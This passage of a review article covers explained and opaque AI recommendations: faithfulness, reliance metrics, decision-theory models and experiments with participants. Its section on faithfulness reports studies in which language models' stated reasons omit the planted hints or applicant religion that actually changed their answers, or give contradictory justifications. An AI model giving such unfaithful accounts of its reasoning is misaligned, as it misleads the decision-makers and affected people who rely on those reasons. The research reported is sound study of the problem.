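# Explained and Unexplained AI Recommendations: Effects on Human Decisions, Preferences and Accountability

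## What an explanation adds to a recommendation, and how its value is measured

Banks, hospitals, employers and funding bodies use AI systems to advise the people who make their decisions. The system produces a recommendation for one case, such as "high risk" or "reject", and a person, the decision-maker, accepts or overrules it. Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an application for a car loan, and the screen shows only "high risk". This is an opaque recommendation. The officer can compare it with their own reading of the file and with what they know of the system's record, but cannot tell why the system produced it. An explanation is content added to the recommendation, such as three reasons for the "high risk" label: debt repayments take 45% of the applicant's income, the applicant started their present job four months ago, and they missed a card payment last year.

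The reasons may help when the officer has private information, which is something relevant that the decision-maker knows and the AI does not. Suppose the officer has learned from a phone call that the applicant changed jobs to take a permanent, better-paid post. The reasons show that the job change counted against the applicant, which the officer could not tell from the bare label, so the officer can discount it. But the same reasons may sound convincing and lead the officer to turn down a good borrower whom they would otherwise have accepted. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes the most common form of explanation as a process of persuasion. Such an explanation sets out the evidence for the recommendation and against the alternatives, and offers little to a person who suspects that the recommendation is wrong.

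### Kinds of explanation

Explanations differ in what they show and in where they come from.

| Kind | What the decision-maker sees | How a system produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for each input, such as debt ratio or length of employment | A method such as SHAP varies which inputs the model has to work with and records how far each one pushes the prediction up or down |
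| Image heat map | Colours over the parts of a scan or photograph that counted most | A program estimates how strongly the output depends on each pixel or patch |
| Similar past cases | Earlier applicants or patients, with what happened to them | A search retrieves the stored cases closest to the present one |
| Narrative explanation | A paragraph of reasons | A language model writes it, for its own recommendation or from another model's attribution scores |
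| Displayed reasoning trace | The working that precedes the answer | A language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the interface shows them |

Attribution scores, heat maps and examples of similar cases are calculated from the model or its data. They can mislead because each simplifies the model, but the calculation ties them to it. Narrative explanations and reasoning traces are text, and a language model can write plausible reasons whether or not those reasons affected the result. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared the two kinds of explanation for deciding whether two records describe the same thing. The language models' own explanations were fluent and took little computing to produce, but were only weakly tied to what drove the output. Separate attribution methods did substantially better but required considerable computing.

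### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and merely plausible if it only sounds as though it does. The loan officer can judge whether a stated reason is plausible, but not whether it is faithful.

The stated reason may contradict the file. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open language models to choose among several candidates and to name what a rejected one lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong, because the text given to the model contained the supposedly missing fact. An officer who reads the file will notice this kind of error.

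A stated reason may also be true of the file without having caused the decision. The user can't tell this from the screen, so researchers test for it by changing the input and checking whether the output changes. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 quiz questions, each accompanied by a user's tentative suggestion of an answer. Every model had to end with a line naming any supplied information on which its answer relied. The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. If the model had given the suggested answer, and gave it at most once in the four repeats, they counted the suggestion as the cause. Nine of the eleven models named the suggestion in only 1–31% of such cases, including 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17% for GPT-6.1-sol. The other two named it more often, but their closing lines were no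 more useful for identifying when it had mattered. GPT-5 mini named the suggestion in 71% of the cases where it had mattered and in 65% of those where it had not.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found the same kind of omission in simulated loan decisions as in quiz questions. They changed only the applicant's religious affiliation in 2,500 synthetic applications. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the change reversed the decision, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion as a reason. In one pair of applications, the model described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan, but described the same ratio as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would have found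 it sensible.

Which text the officer reads also matters. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted misleading hints in multiple-choice questions for twelve open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, a keyword search found some mention of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. The keyword search is crude, and Young's stricter measure of the traces gave rates from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. Still, the gap is large, and a product that shows only the final answer hides most of these mentions.

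In one respect, this should worry a bank less than the headline rates suggest, because those rates cover only cases where the planted material changed the answer. The Zhou experiment had 126 to 396 such cases per model. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Conmy and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary questions with nothing planted. They looked for models that argued for "yes" both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and to the reverse, or for "no" to both. Rates of such contradictions reached 13% in some production models, but were 0.37% and 0.04% in two early reasoning models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is not necessarily unfaithful, because reasoning can be faithful without putting every influence into words. That is a fair point about the definition, but a loan officer still cannot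 correct for a factor that the explanation leaves out.

Training can narrow the gap. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on closing lines that they had corrected using the same removal test. Its score for crediting a suggestion when and only when the suggestion had mattered rose from 0.49 to 0.86; guessing would score 0.50. A version that learned to mention the influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 in that reasoning but 0.50 in the answer shown to the user.

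### Two audiences

Both the loan officer and the applicant may want reasons. The applicant is the affected person, meaning the person someone else is deciding about, and some laws entitle affected people to an explanation.

The loan officer and the applicant want different things from an explanation. The officer has to decide whether to follow this particular recommendation, so the most useful thing to learn may be that the model did not take the new contract into account, or that its training data included few applicants like this one. The applicant, who already has the decision, wants to know whether it rests on a mistake they can challenge, and what they could change before applying again. An explanation such as "Repayments take 45% of income" gives the applicant something to act on, but may add nothing to what the officer already has in the file.

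Unfaithful reasons also harm the officer and the applicant differently. The officer follows bad advice, or rejects good advice, in one case. The applicant may spend a year paying down debts that had little to do with the refusal. An experiment in which officers decide better with explanations therefore doesn't show whether applicants are well served, and vice versa.

### Four outcomes that come apart

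"Explanations help" can mean at least four things. People may like an explanation, finding it clear or reporting more trust in the system. They may follow the recommendation more often, which researchers call reliance. They may make the right decision more often. Explanations may also improve accountability by making it easier to establish afterwards why a loan officer, for example, refused a loan, to contest those reasons, and to make the officer answer for them.

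A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on the next. Miller recounts experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", which includes making people commit to a decision before they see the AI's. These methods slightly reduced the acceptance of wrong advice, but participants liked them least. Ratings are also a poor guide to whether people want an explanation when they are deciding, since some decline to look at one even when it is free. Trust does not determine reliance either. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and have to rely on it anyway. Accountability is even less closely tied to the other measures. A refusal with a clear record of reasons may still be wrong, and one with no record may be right. If the recorded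 reasons are unfaithful, the officer answers for grounds that the AI never used.

Reliance is simple to count, but the counts are easy to misread. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis found eight that reported how often participants agreed with the AI and eight that reported how often participants switched their decision after seeing its advice. Neither measure shows whether the advice was good. To determine that, researchers have to separate the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong.

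| | The AI's recommendation is right | The AI's recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision-maker follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **Decision-maker rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

People overrely on AI when they follow a wrong recommendation and underrely on it when they reject a right one. Researchers often attribute overreliance to automation bias, the assumption that a machine's output must be correct, and underreliance to algorithm aversion, the rejection of advice that people would have accepted from a human.

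The table has a weakness. An officer who had already decided to refuse the loan, and then sees "high risk", lands in the "follows it" row without having relied on anything. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people decide once before the advice and once after it, and by counting only the cases in which the first decision differed from the AI's. They then compute two rates:

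- Of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

In an experiment, 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it, identified by a feature attribution method called LIME. The rate of switching to correct advice was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference on the border of statistical significance. The rate of sticking with one's own answer against wrong advice was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, a difference well within chance. Trust in the AI barely differed between the groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so measuring trust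 alone would have missed the difference in switching.

### The net gain from an explanation

Whether more following means better decisions depends on how often the AI is right. For a choice between two options, such as lend or refuse, the arithmetic is short. Let p be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its recommendation is right. Let g be the extra share of right advice that people follow once they see the explanation, and l the extra share of wrong advice that they follow. Each right recommendation that gains a follower adds a correct decision. Each wrong one that gains a follower removes a correct decision, because with two options a person who rejects wrong advice ends up right. So the change in decision accuracy is

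net gain = p × g − (1 − p) × l

An explanation can raise or lower accuracy depending on how often the AI is right. In an invented example, officers at two banks respond to an explanation in the same way. They follow right advice 80% of the time instead of 70%, so g is 10 points, and wrong advice 55% of the time instead of 40%, so l is 15 points. At the bank whose AI is right 80% of the time, the net gain is 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 15 = 5 points, and the officers' accuracy rises from 68% to 73%. At the bank whose AI is right 55% of the time, the net gain is 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 15 = −1.25 points, and accuracy falls from 65.5% to 64.25%. The explanation breaks even when the AI's accuracy is l ÷ (g + l), which is 60% in this example.

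Agreement with the AI rises by 11 points at the first bank and by about 12 at the second, so a study that measured only agreement would report a slightly larger success at the second bank, where decisions got worse. Better accuracy can also mislead. If an explanation makes people follow right and wrong advice more often by the same amount, g equals l, and the net gain in accuracy is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time, even though people are no better at telling good advice from bad. Evidence of that skill requires g to exceed l, and ideally l to be negative.

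The same arithmetic limits how far an experiment's results apply to a workplace. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of those participants saw. This gave errors far more weight than they would have in ordinary use. Their two rates also cannot be used directly as g and l, because they leave out every case in which the person agreed with the AI from the start.

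The formula gives all errors equal weight. A bank may lose much more when a borrower defaults than when it turns away a good customer, and it would then have to weight the two errors differently. The formula also assumes that p is fixed. This is a safe assumption when a separate program computes attribution scores after the recommendation is made, but less safe with language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking a model to explain its prediction may influence the decision process. The officer who asks for reasons may therefore get a different recommendation than one who doesn't, so a fair comparison would have to measure the AI's accuracy with and without the request.

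## Theory: when reasons help a decision-maker and when withholding them does

Theory is meant to predict how people respond to an explanation, which the net-gain formula takes as given. It starts with an ideal decision-maker who works alone and makes the best possible use of the information on the screen. An explanation that takes no time or effort to read cannot make her decisions worse on average. Withholding the reasons can therefore help only when real people or their workplaces differ from this ideal.

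### Free information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker

The statistician David Blackwell proved the underlying theorem in the early 1950s. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply it to explanations. One of their examples is a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy that finds nothing scores 0, and leaving the patient alone scores a fixed amount in between. An ideal doctor works out the probability of disease from everything she has seen and picks the action with the higher expected score. If V stands for the information she has, her average score over all patients is

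R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

Here v is what she sees for one patient, a is her action, s is the patient's true condition and u is the score. The maximum is inside the average because she can choose a different action for each thing she might see. With less information, she has to choose the same action for some patients she could otherwise have told apart, and that cannot score higher than choosing the best action for each. She can also always ignore the explanation and do what she would have done without it.

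The theorem is about averages, so a true reason can still lead her astray with a particular patient. It also needs a good deal to be true of her and her job. For an opaque recommendation to win, at least one of these assumptions has to fail:

- She interprets the explanation correctly, including why the system showed these reasons and not others.
- She chooses the best action given what she believes.
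- Reading and weighing the reasons takes no time or attention from anything else.
- She wants the right decision, and does not also want to look competent or avoid blame.
- Success means her own payoff, with her effort counted as a cost. A hospital that counts only correct diagnoses may want her to work harder than she would choose to.
- The recommendation stays the same whether or not the system explains it.

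### Private information gives reasons their value

In an invented example, an AI marks a chest X-ray as suspicious. The doctor knows from old scans, which the AI never received, that one shadow on the image is a scar. Half of such alarms are based on the shadow and half on a small spot elsewhere. The chance of cancer is 5% if the AI relied on the shadow and 45% if it relied on the spot. Leaving the patient alone scores 0.30.

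The doctor can only average the two possibilities if the recommendation is opaque. That gives a 25% chance of cancer, so she skips the biopsy and scores 0.30. If she learns what the AI relied on, she skips the biopsy when it was the scar (0.30) and orders one when it was the spot (0.45), for an average of 0.375. A colleague who has never seen the old scans puts the chance of cancer at 45% for both the shadow and the spot. She orders the biopsy whatever the reason, so knowing the reason does not improve her decision. The explanation helps only when combined with the doctor's private information, and a doctor who does not foresee this may not bother to look at the explanation.

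Reasons can also reveal that the doctor and the AI are relying on the same evidence. Say the chance of cancer is 10% before anyone looks at the image, and a shadow of this kind is five times as likely in a patient with cancer as in one without. The shadow raises the chance to 36%. A doctor who has already allowed for the shadow, and then treats the AI's alarm as independent evidence of equal strength, would put the chance at 74%. An explanation that points to the shadow would warn her against counting it twice, a mistake called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies this mistake by modelling a person who has private information but may combine it badly with the AI's recommendation.

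People combine their own knowledge with an algorithm's predictions badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025), participants predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to take a weighted average of their own number and the algorithm's, which raised prediction error by 20–61%. If an algorithm forecasts 100 sales without accounting for a festival that a shopkeeper knows will add 20, the best forecast is 120. A shopkeeper who averages 100 and 120 predicts 110, which leaves out half of the festival's effect. In a second experiment, participants could see which features the algorithm used, though not how it used them, and their error fell by 25%. A shopkeeper who can see that the festival isn't among the algorithm's inputs knows to add its full effect.

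### The most that an explanation can contribute

Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove something that at first seems to contradict the scar example. Attribution scores and heat maps derive from the case's inputs and the AI's prediction, so an ideal doctor who already has both could work out for herself anything they might tell her about the patient. Adding them leaves R unchanged. A real doctor cannot run a neural network in her head. The heat map helps her because it does some of that work. Anyone who expects an explanation of this kind to improve decisions is therefore assuming that people fail to extract everything from the file. (The proof does not cover a system that fetches a further record while explaining itself, since that adds new information.)

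No one who sees the file, the prediction and the explanation can outperform an ideal decision-maker who has only the file. Guo, Ustun and Hullman use that ideal decision-maker's score, R(X), as a ceiling. They subtract from it the best score someone could get by ignoring the files and always making the same decision. In a biopsy problem built from a large database of chest X-rays, the difference was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the score without any files. If the difference had been close to zero, there would have been little point in testing explanations on that problem.

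The ceiling limits how well people can do, but those who start out worse than a fixed rule can improve by more than the difference between that rule and the ceiling. The ceiling also doesn't show whether people already use the information, so Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculate how much the file, or the explanation, would help an ideal decision-maker who already knew what people decide unaided.

They applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the explanations contained almost no information beyond what was already in people's own judgements. The measured effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were poor at it unaided, so there was more to gain. Accuracy rose by 10 points with heat maps and by 8 with similar past reviews, but it also rose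 by 7 with heat maps that highlighted words at random. Random highlighting gives no reasons, so some of these gains probably had little to do with what the explanations said.

The same calculation can guide the design of an explanation. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted SHAP to show which inputs contain information that people's own decisions don't use. In an online experiment, showing this alongside an ordinary SHAP explanation reduced error more than showing the SHAP explanation alone.

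### Readers who misjudge why they see a reason

Most explanations show only a few of the inputs, and the choice of which to show is itself informative. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, compare a sophisticated reader, who considers why the algorithm chose those inputs, with a naive reader, who takes them at face value and assumes the other inputs have typical values.

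One of their examples shows how differently sophisticated and naive readers can fare under the same rule. A case has two hidden numbers. One is 0 or 1, the other is 0 or, say, 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm may reveal only one number. It reveals the small one when the sum is odd and the large one when the sum is even. A sophisticated reader who knows this rule can always work out both numbers. A naive reader who sees only the small number guesses 4.5 for the large one, and the naive reader's squared error averages 10.25 across the four combinations. Always revealing the large number would reduce that error to 0.25.

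Leaving out a true and relevant fact can be best when the reader is naive. Suppose a small house sells for an average price because of its location. A naive reader who hears only that it is small guesses too low, while one who hears nothing guesses about right. Guo and Spiess simulated naive readers on data for about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis–St. Paul. The simulated readers formed more accurate beliefs when they saw up to ten features, chosen separately for each home, than when they saw all 43. The algorithm showed facts but made no recommendation, so the result compares fewer reasons with more, not an unexplained recommendation with an explained one. A loan officer who sees only the "top three factors" behind a refusal is in much the same position as these readers.

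### Disagreements over what is there and over what it means

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, argue for hiding reasons even from a decision-maker who reasons perfectly. Their argument depends on why she and the AI disagree.

In their model, a patient may have a disease, and there are two places to look for signs of it. In the critical place, a sign is present exactly when the patient has the disease, while in the other, a sign appears by chance, whether or not the patient has it. Each place is equally likely to be the critical one, and nobody knows for certain which it is.

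The doctor and the AI each have two skills. Attention is the probability of spotting a sign that is there. Comprehension is the probability of judging correctly which place is critical. They make their errors independently, and three further assumptions matter:

- Both may miss a sign, but neither ever sees one that is not there.
- Fewer than half of patients have the disease, and the meaningless sign is no more common than the disease.
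- Both are skilled enough that a sign seen only in the place they consider irrelevant does not change their answer.

Under these assumptions, the doctor and the AI each diagnose disease exactly when they detect a sign in the place they treat as critical. The doctor decides first. The interesting case is when she diagnoses no disease and the AI then diagnoses disease.

This can happen in two ways. In an attention difference, the AI has found a sign that the doctor missed in the place she considers critical. In a comprehension difference, the AI, like the doctor, finds nothing there and bases its recommendation on a sign in the other place.

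If she sees the AI's reasons, she can tell whether the difference is one of attention or comprehension. An attention difference always changes her mind because the AI never invents signs, so she must have overlooked one. A comprehension difference changes her mind only if her comprehension is below a threshold, which rises with the AI's comprehension.

If she sees only the recommendation, she has to guess why the AI disagrees. Her belief becomes a weighted average:

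P(disease) = P(attention) × P(disease | attention) + P(comprehension) × P(disease | comprehension)

P(disease | attention) is always above one half, so it can raise the overall average above one half even when P(disease | comprehension) is below it. The doctor then follows a recommendation she would have rejected had she known the reason for it. Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect. In their first proposition, the comprehension threshold is at least as high without reasons as with them, and strictly higher unless the doctor never misses a sign or the AI's comprehension is perfect.

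The gap also widens as her attention gets worse, because she thinks it more likely that she missed something. With the values Li and colleagues use in one illustration, where the doctor spots 82% of signs, their formulas give a threshold of 79% with reasons and 85% without. If she spotted only 50%, the thresholds would be 80% and 94%. For very skilled doctors the gap can reverse, because they discount a bare recommendation but still give way to reasons that point to a sign they missed.

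Hiding the AI's reasons still cannot make the doctor more accurate, and it may make her less so. Blackwell's theorem applies because in this part of the model she wants only the right answer. By the second proposition, hiding the reasons can do harm even when she and the AI agree. Suppose both say "no disease", but the AI spotted a sign in the place she considers critical and dismissed it as meaningless. If she sees this, and trusts her own comprehension enough, she changes her answer to "disease" and is right more often than not. If she sees only that the AI agrees with her, she has no reason to reconsider. Schemmer and colleagues' two reliance rates would miss this benefit of showing reasons because they leave out cases of initial agreement.

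### Reputation

Withholding reasons starts to help when the doctor cares how competent she appears. Li and colleagues now suppose that some doctors are experts, who always judge the critical place correctly, while the others judge it less well than the AI. A supervisor wants to know which doctors are experts, and the doctor cares only about the supervisor's opinion of her. The supervisor sees her findings, her first and final decisions, and everything the AI displays.

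When a doctor and an AI disagree because they understand the case differently, and the AI's reasons are shown, an expert doctor should keep her own answer. A weaker doctor should switch to the AI's answer, but switching would reveal that she is not an expert. She therefore keeps her own answer, as an expert would, and is wrong more often than necessary.

When the reasons are hidden, the supervisor can no longer tell whether the AI caught an oversight or overruled the doctor's judgement. If the AI is good enough that even an expert would follow its recommendation without seeing reasons, the weaker doctor can follow it too without looking weak. The supervisor is not fooled. With or without reasons, all doctors act alike, so the supervisor cannot learn from their behaviour who is an expert.

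Under the third proposition, hiding reasons then raises average accuracy if experts are a small enough share of doctors. Experts become less accurate because they now follow the AI in cases where they would otherwise have been right. As an illustration, suppose that 40% of patients have the disease, the meaningless sign appears in 10%, doctors spot 82% of signs and the AI spots 92%. The AI judges the critical place correctly 95% of the time, and the weaker doctors do so 88% of the time. With these invented values, the model's formulas imply that hiding the reasons raises the weaker doctors' accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points and lowers the experts' by about 0.6. Average accuracy therefore rises unless experts make up more than about 85% of doctors.

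The result depends on some strong conditions. With the values just given, a perfect expert would follow the AI blindly only if it judged the critical place correctly at least 88% of the time. Li and colleagues note that a lower accuracy would be enough if the experts were not perfect. The type of error matters too. If the AI never missed a sign but sometimes reported one that was not there, telling the doctor what it had spotted would be less convincing, and hiding the reasons would make the AI less persuasive. A tool that raises many false alarms may be closer to that case. The advantage of opacity may also disappear if later audits stop weaker doctors from passing as experts by sticking to their own judgment.

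There are other ways to deal with the reputation problem. If the supervisor eventually learns the correct diagnosis, accuracy when the reasons are shown stays the same or improves, although a doctor who cares about little except her reputation will behave as before. The doctor could also consult the AI in private, so that the supervisor sees only her final decision. Li and colleagues show that this improves accuracy in the special case where the disease and the meaningless sign are equally common. Where private consultation is possible, it seems better than withholding the reasons, because the doctor still sees them, but it leaves less of a record of how she decided.

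### A simplified example

This simplified example, with invented numbers, keeps the structure of the argument but leaves out the signs and places. A doctor and an AI disagree. An attention difference causes 30% of such disagreements, and in those the AI is right with probability 0.9. A comprehension difference causes the other 70%, and in those the AI is right with probability 0.4. There are only two possible answers, so whenever the AI is wrong, the doctor is right.

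With the reasons shown, she follows the AI on attention differences and keeps her own answer on comprehension differences, so she is right in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 69% of disagreements. With the reasons hidden, she knows only the AI's average accuracy across disagreements, which is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%. Because this is more than half, she always follows the AI and is right 55% of the time. Hiding the reasons therefore raises the share of these recommendations she follows from 30% to 100% but makes her decisions worse.

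If the AI is right in 60% of comprehension differences instead of 40%, a doctor who cares only about accuracy should follow it in every disagreement. She would be right 69% of the time with or without reasons. But if visibly deferring on a matter of judgement would hurt her reputation, she refuses to follow the AI on comprehension differences when the reasons are shown, and is right in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55% of disagreements. When the reasons are hidden, she can follow it every time and be right in 69%.

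| | AI's accuracy on comprehension differences | Right with reasons shown | Right with reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares only about accuracy | 0.4 | 69% | 55% |
| She cares only about accuracy | 0.6 | 69% | 69% |
| Her reputation stops her deferring on judgement | 0.6 | 55% | 69% |

The whole 14-point advantage of withholding the reasons comes from the reputational motive. A hospital that removed this motive could show the reasons without losing accuracy, but if a hospital cannot remove the motive, a legal duty to show the reasons would lower accuracy.

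### The incentive to look again

Li and colleagues give another argument for withholding the AI's reasons, which applies even without a supervisor. After getting the AI's recommendation, the doctor may be able to gather more evidence at some cost, for instance by ordering another test. If she sees the reasons, she can tell when the extra test is unlikely to be worth it, so she sometimes skips it. Without them, she may test every time.

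Suppose, again with invented numbers, that another test would add 6 percentage points of accuracy in half of cases and 2 points in the other half, and that the doctor can tell which half a case is in only from the AI's reasons. She counts the effort of each test as equal to a loss of 3 points. With the reasons, she orders the test only in the first half of cases, which adds 3 points of accuracy on average for an average effort equal to 1.5 points. Without them, she expects the test to add 4 points on average, so she always orders it, at an effort equal to 3 points. Hiding the reasons therefore gives patients 1 more point of accuracy on average but lowers the doctor's own net gain from 1.5 points to 1. Blackwell's theorem still holds for her, but not for the patients, who don't bear the burden of her effort.

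This claim has less formal support than the rest of the model, only a single example in which the AI never spots any sign of disease and so always recommends "no disease". The logic does extend to an AI that spots very few signs.

### Cheaper checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simpler account, arguing that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets a person check whether the recommendation is right. Its main example is a maze in which the AI says that a path to the exit exists. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in a few seconds. Computer science has many problems like this, where finding an answer takes very long but checking one is quick.

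The gain is easy to calculate. As before, p is the AI's accuracy; let q be the person's accuracy when working alone. If checking is perfect, the person accepts every right answer and solves the rest unaided, so the two together are right with probability

p + (1 − p) × q

Even a very poor AI is useful if its right answers are easy to recognise. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time alone reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with its help. Checking the AI's answer also saves time if it takes less than p times as long as solving the problem, where p is the probability that the AI is right. If a maze takes 60 seconds to solve and the AI is right 80% of the time, checking saves time if it takes under 48 seconds.

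Checkability is a matter of degree, so a drawing of 90% of the path through a maze would probably still help. An explanation can also let people confirm an answer but not rule it out, since an illegal path shows that this explanation is wrong but not that the maze has no exit. The same type of explanation can be checkable in one task and useless in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't establish whether the reviewer liked the film, because the verdict may come in the last line.

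Most decisions in which people use AI advice are more like the film review. No one can check today whether a borrower will repay next year. A loan officer can look for a flaw in the AI's reasons, but Fok and Weld think this seldom works. The officer may miss an error because the AI's reason sounds sensible, or reject good advice because the reason is bad. Even an officer who correctly spots a flaw still has to decide the case from scratch.

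Faithfulness matters less on this view. If the AI found the path by some method unrelated to the drawing, the drawing still proves that there is a way out. That seems right for mazes, but the reasons given for a loan recommendation don't prove that it is correct, so they are useful to the loan officer only if they accurately describe what drove it.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that an explanation can be useful even if it cannot be checked. Some information provides little evidence about the right answer but helps people use what they know, such as a warning that the AI is unreliable on a certain type of case. In the scar example, learning that the AI relied on the shadow does not prove that the patient is healthy, but it helps this doctor decide how much weight to give the alarm. Fok and Weld would presumably call this a revealed flaw, which they allow for but consider rare. How common it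 is depends on how often decision-makers know something relevant that the AI does not, which will differ between a doctor with years of notes on a patient and a stranger rating reviews online.

The verification account also explains the difference between attention and comprehension. A doctor can check the reason "There is a spot here" by looking, but not the reason "Spots like this are usually malignant."

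### Predictions that data could test

If Li and colleagues are right, the kind of disagreement should affect acceptance only when people see the AI's reasons. An experiment could test this by having the AI point to details that participants overlooked in some cases and weigh familiar details differently in others. Li and colleagues cite a finding that radiologists relied on AI more for lung cancer, where the main task is to spot a nodule, than for breast imaging, where more depends on interpretation. That fits the model, but the two kinds of imaging may differ in many other ways. A sharper test would measure attention, because hiding the reasons should increase acceptance most among people who miss the most, such as radiologists at the end of a long shift.

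Testing the claim about reputation requires an experiment that varies both whether participants see the AI's reasons and whether an evaluator sees how they responded to the AI. Withholding reasons should improve accuracy only when the evaluator is watching. If it improved accuracy for participants who used the AI in private, reputation could not be the explanation. The experimenter should also record cases where the person and the AI initially agreed, because the model predicts that reasons will correct some shared mistakes.

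Researchers can test the value of private information by giving a relevant fact to only some participants. Reasons should help those participants and do little for the rest. Existing records can also show whether experts know anything that the algorithm does not. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes looking at cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart. If the experts' judgements still predict outcomes among those cases, the experts must be using information that the algorithm does not, and reasons could help them.

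Fok and Weld's sorting of 29 published results suggests that explanations help when people can check them. They count only five of the explanations as checkable, and those five are also the only results in which they credit the explanation with helping people and AI together outperform both the people alone and the AI alone. But they sorted the studies after the results were in, so a prediction made in advance would carry more weight, and they offer one. In their example, people must decide which of three exits from a maze is closest. A drawing of the shortest path to the exit the AI recommends should not help much, because it leaves the other two unchecked, but drawings of the shortest paths to all three exits should help.

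## Laboratory experiments with general participants

To test whether reasons improve decisions, researchers can randomly assign participants to groups, give every group the same cases and AI recommendations, and show the AI's reasons to only some groups. Most researchers hire participants online and pay them a few dollars to classify reviews, solve puzzles or check claims. These participants aren't making decisions about real patients or borrowers, but the researchers know the right answers and can choose how often the AI is wrong, so they can measure overreliance and underreliance separately.

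### Early experiments, 2021–2023

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had about 1,600 crowd workers judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI's help raised accuracy, but adding explanations did not raise it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The comparison group saw the AI's confidence as well as its answer, which made it a stronger baseline than a group shown the answer alone.

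*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) asked 300 participants to predict either whether someone earned more than a set amount or whether a defendant would reoffend. Some worked alone, some saw only the AI's prediction, and some also saw a short rule describing when the model makes that prediction. Seeing the prediction tended to improve accuracy, but adding the rule made no reliable difference.

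Neither result shows whether people ignored the reasons or read them and could not use them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people were not thinking hard enough. They asked 199 participants to cut the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing one ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some participants saw each suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient first, wait for the suggestion, or click to ask for it. These designs, meant to make people think first, are the "cognitive forcing" that Miller describes. They reduced overreliance mainly among people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may do least for those who most readily defer to a machine.

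Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) thought instead that people weigh the effort of checking against the potential gain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In difficult mazes, a path drawn on the screen let people check the AI's answer quickly, and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. This advantage depended on the explanation being easy to check. Raising the payment for a correct answer also reduced overreliance. The result fits Fok and Weld's account of why explanations help. It also means that "explanations do not reduce overreliance" is too strong a conclusion to draw from the 2021 experiments, whose explanations gave people no easy way to check the answer.

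### Narrative explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which general users found narrative explanations more convincing than the underlying attribution scores in 93% of cases. The narratives also improved people's understanding of the model but did not change how often they agreed with it.

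Marusich and colleagues then tested how explanations affected decisions, with 320 people recruited online. Each person judged 20 records, predicting either whether an adult earned more than a set amount or whether a school student would pass. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, supplied predictions that were right about 67–76% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw a narrative explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word to discourage skipping, and everyone learned the right answer after each case.

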